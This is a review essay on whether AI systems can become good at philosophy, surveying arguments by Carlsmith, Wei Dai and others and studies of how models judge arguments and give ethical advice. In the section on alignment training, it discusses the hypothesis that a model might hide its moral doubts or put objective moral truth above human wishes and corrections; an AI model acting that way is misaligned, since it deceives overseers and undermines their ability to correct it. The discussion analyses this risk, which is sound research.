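### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, is more hopeful in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Like Dai, he treats philosophy as a way of handling distributional shift. People have settled habits for applying words like "honest" or "wrong" to familiar cases, and they use philosophy to extend those habits to new cases, such as medical experiments on pigs. He suspects that some of these questions have no objectively correct answer, so he wants AI to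 do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability, since an AI that is better than people at everything is also better at philosophy. He is mainly concerned about whether it will use that ability as people would want. But the argument about capability is true by definition, so it cannot show that the first AI systems to take over most research will be good at philosophy. Carlsmith accepts that the timing may matter.

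He also thinks people can overstate how much philosophy AI safety needs. An AI does not need subtle ethics to recognise that killing everyone is unacceptable, and people survive many philosophical mistakes. Developers could first build AI that avoids obvious disasters, then use it to work on the subtler questions.

Carlsmith thinks people may not be able to leave the question of what counts as manipulation for later research. An AI that can predict how a person will react to every possible wording has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and people have no well-developed theory of this. The AI often cannot ask the person, because the situation may be too complicated for them to understand, there may be no time, or the wording of the question may determine the answer. People would also be relying on AI systems able to manipulate them while they did the later research.

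Carlsmith proposes training AI on excellent human examples, particularly of people reasoning through real decisions, and using the best human evaluators, then scalable oversight. Researchers would also study how AI generalises and inspect its internal reasoning. He admits that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other speculative work. Forecasters can practise on short-term questions and see how they turn out, but nobody gets that feedback in ethics.

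Dai replied in January 2026 with five objections:

1. Human examples and evaluations are slow and expensive, and have no trustworthy foundation. If AI surpasses people in most fields while its philosophy lags, it may be too late to stop.
2. Human evaluations do not seem safe when a superhuman AI is optimising for them.
3. Scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far and seems to face special difficulties in philosophy.
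4. AI may not learn all the important parts of human philosophy in time, even if it looks competent.
5. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or compromise between the two, and Dai finds none of these acceptable.

He later softened the claim that it would be too late. AI systems might realise they are bad at philosophy and understand why this calls for a pause, but he expects them to lack that judgement by default as well.

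Even if Carlsmith's methods worked perfectly, someone would still have to choose between traditions. Carlsmith compares this choice to asking whose values an AI should be aligned with, and takes no strong position. His other methods may help people detect manipulation or careless reasoning, but they do not provide the feedback that ethics lacks.

### The escalating ladder

*Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), which the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, proposes letting each generation of AI grade the next. Human philosophers would first grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce an AI somewhat better than most philosophers. That AI would grade its successor, and so on. Developers could run several of these sequences separately, and people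 would trust the answers on which they converged.

The plan depends on the premise that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Parfit, whose work is easier to recognise as very good philosophy than to match. But recognising Parfit's skill does not tell readers whether he is right, and many who admire him think some of his conclusions are false. The blogger grants that a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case the ladders might never converge on the truth. At some level, people might also stop being better at recognising good work than at producing it, though the blogger would find an abrupt stop surprising.

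Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on sound standards and none could repair an earlier mistake. Sound standards would then have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. Later generations might correct some mistakes, but they would need a standard that the earlier mistake had not affected. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

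Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different approaches to reasoning, for example giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects like mathematics and forecasting, and trust that one on philosophy. This test has an advantage over the ladder because it does not depend on anyone's philosophical taste. However, the blogger notes that ethics may require the right starting intuitions, and success at forecasting would not show that an AI has them.

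### Whether alignment training suppresses doubt

Carlsmith treats disposition as a separate problem from capability, but Dai argued in a later post that training an AI to be aligned may make it worse at philosophy. Nobody has solved metaethics, the study of what values and moral claims are, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about it. Some of the possible answers imply that an AI should not always serve people. If there are objective moral truths, for instance, an AI should probably follow them over conflicting human wishes. An AI that takes this possibility seriously cannot be certain that obeying people is right.

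Training that rewards firm alignment could therefore penalise the reasoning that leads to such doubts. Dai suggests that the AI might insist that there are no moral truths, since that view makes obedience easiest to justify. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts but hide them, which would be deceptive. He sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, because an AI that is better at philosophy than its users would often have to accept corrections it has good reason to think are wrong.

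A commenter asked whether developers could avoid the conflict by dividing the work among separate systems. One would do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent, others would plan on behalf of people, and simple tools would follow instructions. The commenter was unsure whether some version of the problem would remain.

Dai offers no experiment to show that training has these effects, and he assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does. His argument is strongest against training that demands certainty. A civil servant can doubt a policy and still carry it out, and an AI might accept correction while saying openly that this could be a mistake. Dai was unsure how much weight to give the argument, but it made him less hopeful about getting AI that is both aligned with people and very good at philosophy. Apart from a lasting pause in AI development,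 that had been his main hope for a good future.

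## Replies and observations: will AI become good at philosophy without special effort?

Dai explains why training could fail to make AI good at philosophy, but he doesn't show that it will fail. Several of his readers thought AI would learn philosophy along with everything else, or that people could safely leave it until later.

### Competence by default

The longest challenge to *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* came from a LessWrong commenter who suggested that AI could learn philosophy from existing texts and human evaluation. The commenter first asked how hard philosophy is compared with other work, such as whether the skill of a Harvard philosophy graduate student would be one of the last things AI acquires before it can take over the world, and whether robots that can tidy any room and do the laundry would arrive sooner.

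Dai gave no ranking. In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog judged that current models' philosophical answers were better than most undergraduates' but worse than doctoral students'. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that graduate-level work was not especially distant. The commenter also asked whether the danger is that AI will fall short of the best human philosophers, or that the world needs philosophy better than any human's. Dai left this open too. The distinction matters because human texts and human raters are more likely to help AI reach human level than surpass it.

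Bentham's Bulldog gives a fuller argument that skill might transfer. Evolution selected people for having children, and being right about the nature of time didn't help with that. Yet evolution produced a general ability to reason, which people then used to discover that some philosophical theories are false. Training an AI to reason well in general might have the same side effect. The blogger doesn't think this is certain, because reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs consistent with one another, and an AI that starts from the wrong intuitions would then stay wrong. The blogger gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't say when. Dai worries largely about the timing, since human philosophers have needed centuries to make the progress they have.

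The LessWrong commenter also expected people to notice if AI was bad at philosophy. People would not willingly give power to AIs they knew to be bad philosophers, just as nobody would employ AI mathematicians known to be bad at mathematics. The commenter acknowledged that this argument fails if people cannot tell good philosophy from bad, but asked why that would be more pressing than AI proposing economic policies that only look good. Both seemed to the commenter to be cases of a general problem, that training on human approval rewards whatever looks good to people, and the commenter thought researchers would do better to work on that problem.

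Dai's answer that bad economic policies can probably be undone explains why philosophical mistakes might be worse, but not why researchers should study philosophy separately. One possible reason is that in most fields they can eventually find out whether a general solution worked, because a bad policy leaves people poorer or a bad design breaks. In philosophy they would have to trust that it had worked. Even so, a general solution would be worth having first, so the commenter is largely right about priorities.

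The commenter also found it unclear what would go wrong, and did not expect humanity to tell its AIs to "solve ethics" and then carry out the answer. Dai replied with a list of dangers that began with the failure of efforts to align superintelligent AI, though he did not explain how bad philosophy would cause it. The others, including technology advancing faster than wisdom, the lock-in of values, and persuasive bad arguments, could arise without anyone putting an AI in charge of ethics. As a present-day example of technology advancing faster than wisdom, he pointed to people who want to advance AI without regard to safety because they think it will adopt their values automatically.

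Dai added that in a saner world, philosophers and AI researchers might already have studied the commenter's questions together and concluded that there was no risk, but he saw nobody doing that work. Its absence is a good reason to investigate, but we can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to be bad at philosophy.

### Leaving philosophy until later, or to science

Another LessWrong commenter thought it would be enough for people to avoid losing power to AI. On this view, advanced AIs will be able to do philosophy if they have a motive to, so nobody needs to work out the answers beforehand. "Industrial production of high quality philosophy" can follow later if people keep that option open. The commenter compared this to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and said the first powerful AIs don't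 need to attempt that either.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must settle ethics before building AI. But some of Dai's dangers arise while people are still in charge, such as a government fixing its ideology in place forever. Dai also describes morality as largely a status game, in which people gain standing from the values they profess, so people may not reflect carefully even if they keep the option to.

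Some decisions may also be too urgent to postpone. Dai has described an AI, loyal to its user, that has to decide during a period of very fast change which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, and whether to grant a request that may harm the user by the user's own values. The user may be bad at philosophy, and the AI may be unable to predict what the user would conclude after years of thought.

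A third commenter wanted science to take over philosophical questions. They argued that when scientists become able to study something only philosophers used to discuss, they often find an answer no philosopher had considered. Their example was Richard Feynman's version of quantum mechanics, in which a particle's behaviour comes from adding up every path it could take. The commenter therefore had more hope in superintelligent AI extending science than in AI philosophers, who might just list more and more possible answers. For ethics, this would mean basing AI's values on the biology of how human values evolved.

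The same commenter hoped that studying the inner workings of AI models would help philosophers of mind. Dai agreed that this might bring progress and asked which questions it could answer. The commenter had no idea, and said history suggested the answer would be stranger than anyone could now imagine.

The proposal is promising for questions about minds. Experiments might reveal whether a bee feels anything, which would change the dispute between the bee and the farmer. Biology might also explain why most people give insects so little weight, but that explanation would not settle whether they are right to do so. Someone who decides that we should follow evolved values has already taken a philosophical position.

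### A field without an agenda

Commenting on the EA Forum copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Will Aldred found Dai's case persuasive but could not imagine many people moving into the area. He said it had no research agenda divided into manageable problems, only the whole problem of getting advanced AI to do philosophy well, and that training programmes for new AI safety researchers offered no mentors in it. He added that money and prestige drew promising people towards experimental work on making AI follow its users' intentions.

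Dai suggested that people start by discussing the problem more, since he had never heard a professional philosopher say publicly that AI might be comparatively bad at philosophy. Funders could announce that they would support such work. Researchers could study what would make politicians and the heads of AI companies take the problem seriously, or design benchmarks that are hard to pass without real improvement. Elsewhere, Dai has asked philosophers to spend their time explaining these problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, because working on them directly is very hard. The subject has since drawn more attention, including Carlsmith's essay. On Forethought's podcast in June 2026, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether well-designed institutions could make philosophical agreement unnecessary.

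Dai's worry about undeserved trust is also his best answer to the claim that people would notice incompetence. He wrote that AIs in early 2024 were so bad at philosophy that almost nobody trusted them with it. If they seemed to improve and many more people came to trust them, it could be hard to change those people's minds. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, his collection of short posts on LessWrong, he extends this worry to people working on the problem. He thinks a defence against AI persuasion may need a solution to metaphilosophy, which could take decades. A movement that ignores this might fill up with people whose jobs and standing depend on believing they have good solutions.

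Researchers need benchmarks to tell whether AI is getting better at philosophy, but a benchmark that rewards convincing prose would create the false sense of security that Dai fears.

### If philosophy is one science among others

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues against Dai from the nature of philosophy. Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In his view, it seeks knowledge, shares some of their methods, and advances more through small contributions from thousands of researchers than through the visions of a few geniuses.

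If that is right, an AI that can use the methods of the other sciences should also be able to use those of philosophy. And if progress comes in small steps, developers could run many copies of an AI on separate parts of a problem, as they would in any other science.

The post nevertheless concludes, tentatively, that Dai is more likely to be right, and was published to get the opposing view into circulation. A shorter version from six months earlier leaned towards Williamson.

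Dai replied by asking why people understand philosophy so much less well if it is just another science. Logic and set theory give mathematicians a formal account of what a proof is, and Solomonoff induction does something similar for scientific prediction. These accounts are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. Dai thinks people make faster progress in mathematics and science, and are succeeding in making AI good at both, because they understand these fields better.

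Part of this explanation is doubtful. Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computation, so no real computer can run it, and scientists made great progress long before it existed. Natural science has depended much more on experiments that can contradict a theory. Formal logic does matter directly in mathematics, because it lets software check proofs. So the difference between fields that matters for AI may be whether answers can be checked reliably, and formalisation is one way to make that possible.

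Commenters also raised this difference. One observed that contradictions are harder to see in philosophy than in mathematics, and that evidence can't correct a hypothesis nobody can test. Another argued that a physicist can define her terms and move on, while a philosopher has to keep questioning her concepts. The post's author replied that other sciences depend on concepts too, so this looked like a difference of degree. A difference of degree could still be enough to justify Dai's concern that philosophy will fall behind, because a small difference in speed becomes a large gap if technology advances fast enough.

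### How well models judge arguments

Philosophers often agree that an argument is good while disagreeing about its conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this agreement to test AI without knowing the right answers in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and philosophy of mind. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on strength, correctness, how central a point it attacked and several other qualities, and gave it an overall score.

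One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A bad critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what she believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. A good critique, which all three experts scored at 0.95 or more, identifies the hidden moral claim in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true.

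The researchers scored each model on pairs of critiques of the same text. A model that ranked a pair in the same order as the expert got an error of 0. Otherwise its error was the difference between the expert's two scores. Suppose the expert gave three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model swapped only the top two. It would get one of the three pairs wrong, for an average error of 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Over the whole test, the average error was 0.173 for random ranking, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model.

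Newer and larger models generally did better, which supports the idea that philosophical judgement improves with general ability. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped. It cut Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that it does not carry over to philosophy.

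The error figures measure agreement with one expert, Emery Cooper, who rated almost every critique and rechecked the ratings on which she and the strongest AI raters disagreed most. Models could also score well by recognising style, because the long critiques the researchers wrote were nearly always strong and the AI-written ones tended to be weak. Still, the Aunt Dahlia case involves a real error that people can identify, so Dai's claim that good philosophy is hard to recognise applies more to conclusions than to single steps in an argument.

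A second test resembles the long dispute over the definition of knowledge. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) gave models simple definitions of 20 concepts. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. When a game was defined as an activity done for fun, a model offered the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five human raters (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted it.

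Of 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5, the human raters judged 32 per cent valid on average, while Opus judged 60 per cent valid. Opus agreed with individual raters about as often as they agreed with one another, but in 96 of its 108 disagreements with them, Opus accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. If the humans were right, Opus was too lenient, and such a bias would matter for any plan in which AI grades its successors, such as the escalating ladder.

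Over 50 rounds of play with a mixture of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy stopped rising after the second round. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Some fall is natural, since a better definition has fewer real faults to find. Opus did the grading, and Drucker and Mahowald did not have human philosophers play for the same number of rounds. Still, the result is what Dai would expect of a system that can produce objections and replies but lacks whatever lets philosophers improve over the long run.

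Other results are more favourable to AI. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models match or exceed experts at identifying and weighing the morally relevant facts in a case, and that better methods of questioning bring out this ability even in some smaller models. This conflicts with the results of MoReBench, a 2025 test in which models showed limited moral reasoning when scored against human checklists. Noticing what matters in a case is a large part of ethical skill, but experts who agree on the relevant considerations can still disagree about the verdict.

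In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), raters who did not know who had written each philosophical text scored AI higher than human experts for rigour (4.4 to 3.9) and originality (3.8 to 3.6). Philosophers interviewed for the same study had insisted that originality was uniquely human. The scores measure how good the writing seemed to the raters, so they cannot show whether the AI's philosophy was better or only more convincing.

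### Ethical advice that people prefer

Studies of ethical advice have the same limitation. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked GPT-4 for advice on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave it one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. Raters who did not know which advice came from AI found it about as useful as Appiah's when they scored the two separately, and chose the AI's advice 57 per cent of the time when they saw both.

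Members of the public chose it 59.6 per cent of the time and business students 51.3 per cent. A panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the figure could easily be due to chance. The ratings are from 2023, and the model used is now very old.

Their main experiment, with 642 people, bears on whether the public would withhold trust from AI. Before participants saw any advice, they chose a human adviser 72.6 per cent of the time. When they could read both pieces of advice and knew which came from the human, this fell to 53.2 per cent. People gave up much of their caution after reading a few good answers, without any evidence that the advice was right.

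Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison between Appiah and GPT-4o in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the raters' opinion, the AI's advice was more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no clear difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings because the dilemmas are so difficult.

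Style may explain some of the preference. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that American adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students on almost every quality, including virtue and intelligence. They warned that people might accept harmful moral guidance uncritically. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the wording of the answers. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style, but they still measured only how useful the advice seemed.

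In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice attributed to ChatGPT or a human moral adviser, then judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice moved their judgements whether or not it came with reasons. This weakens the hope that people would notice bad philosophy, at least when members of the public are answering a quick question.

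### The contrast with mathematics

In mathematics, people can check an answer without relying on how convincing it looks. By late 2026 AI systems had proved major conjectures, and software had checked several of the proofs step by step. A reader who cannot follow one of these checked proofs can still know that the theorem is true.

This success fits Dai's prediction that AI will excel in other fields, but it cannot confirm that philosophy will lag. Confirming that would require measuring how often AI is right about disputed philosophical questions, but every test above measures agreement with experts or readers' approval. The success also does not refute him, because developers could reward correct proofs automatically and have no such reward for correct philosophy.
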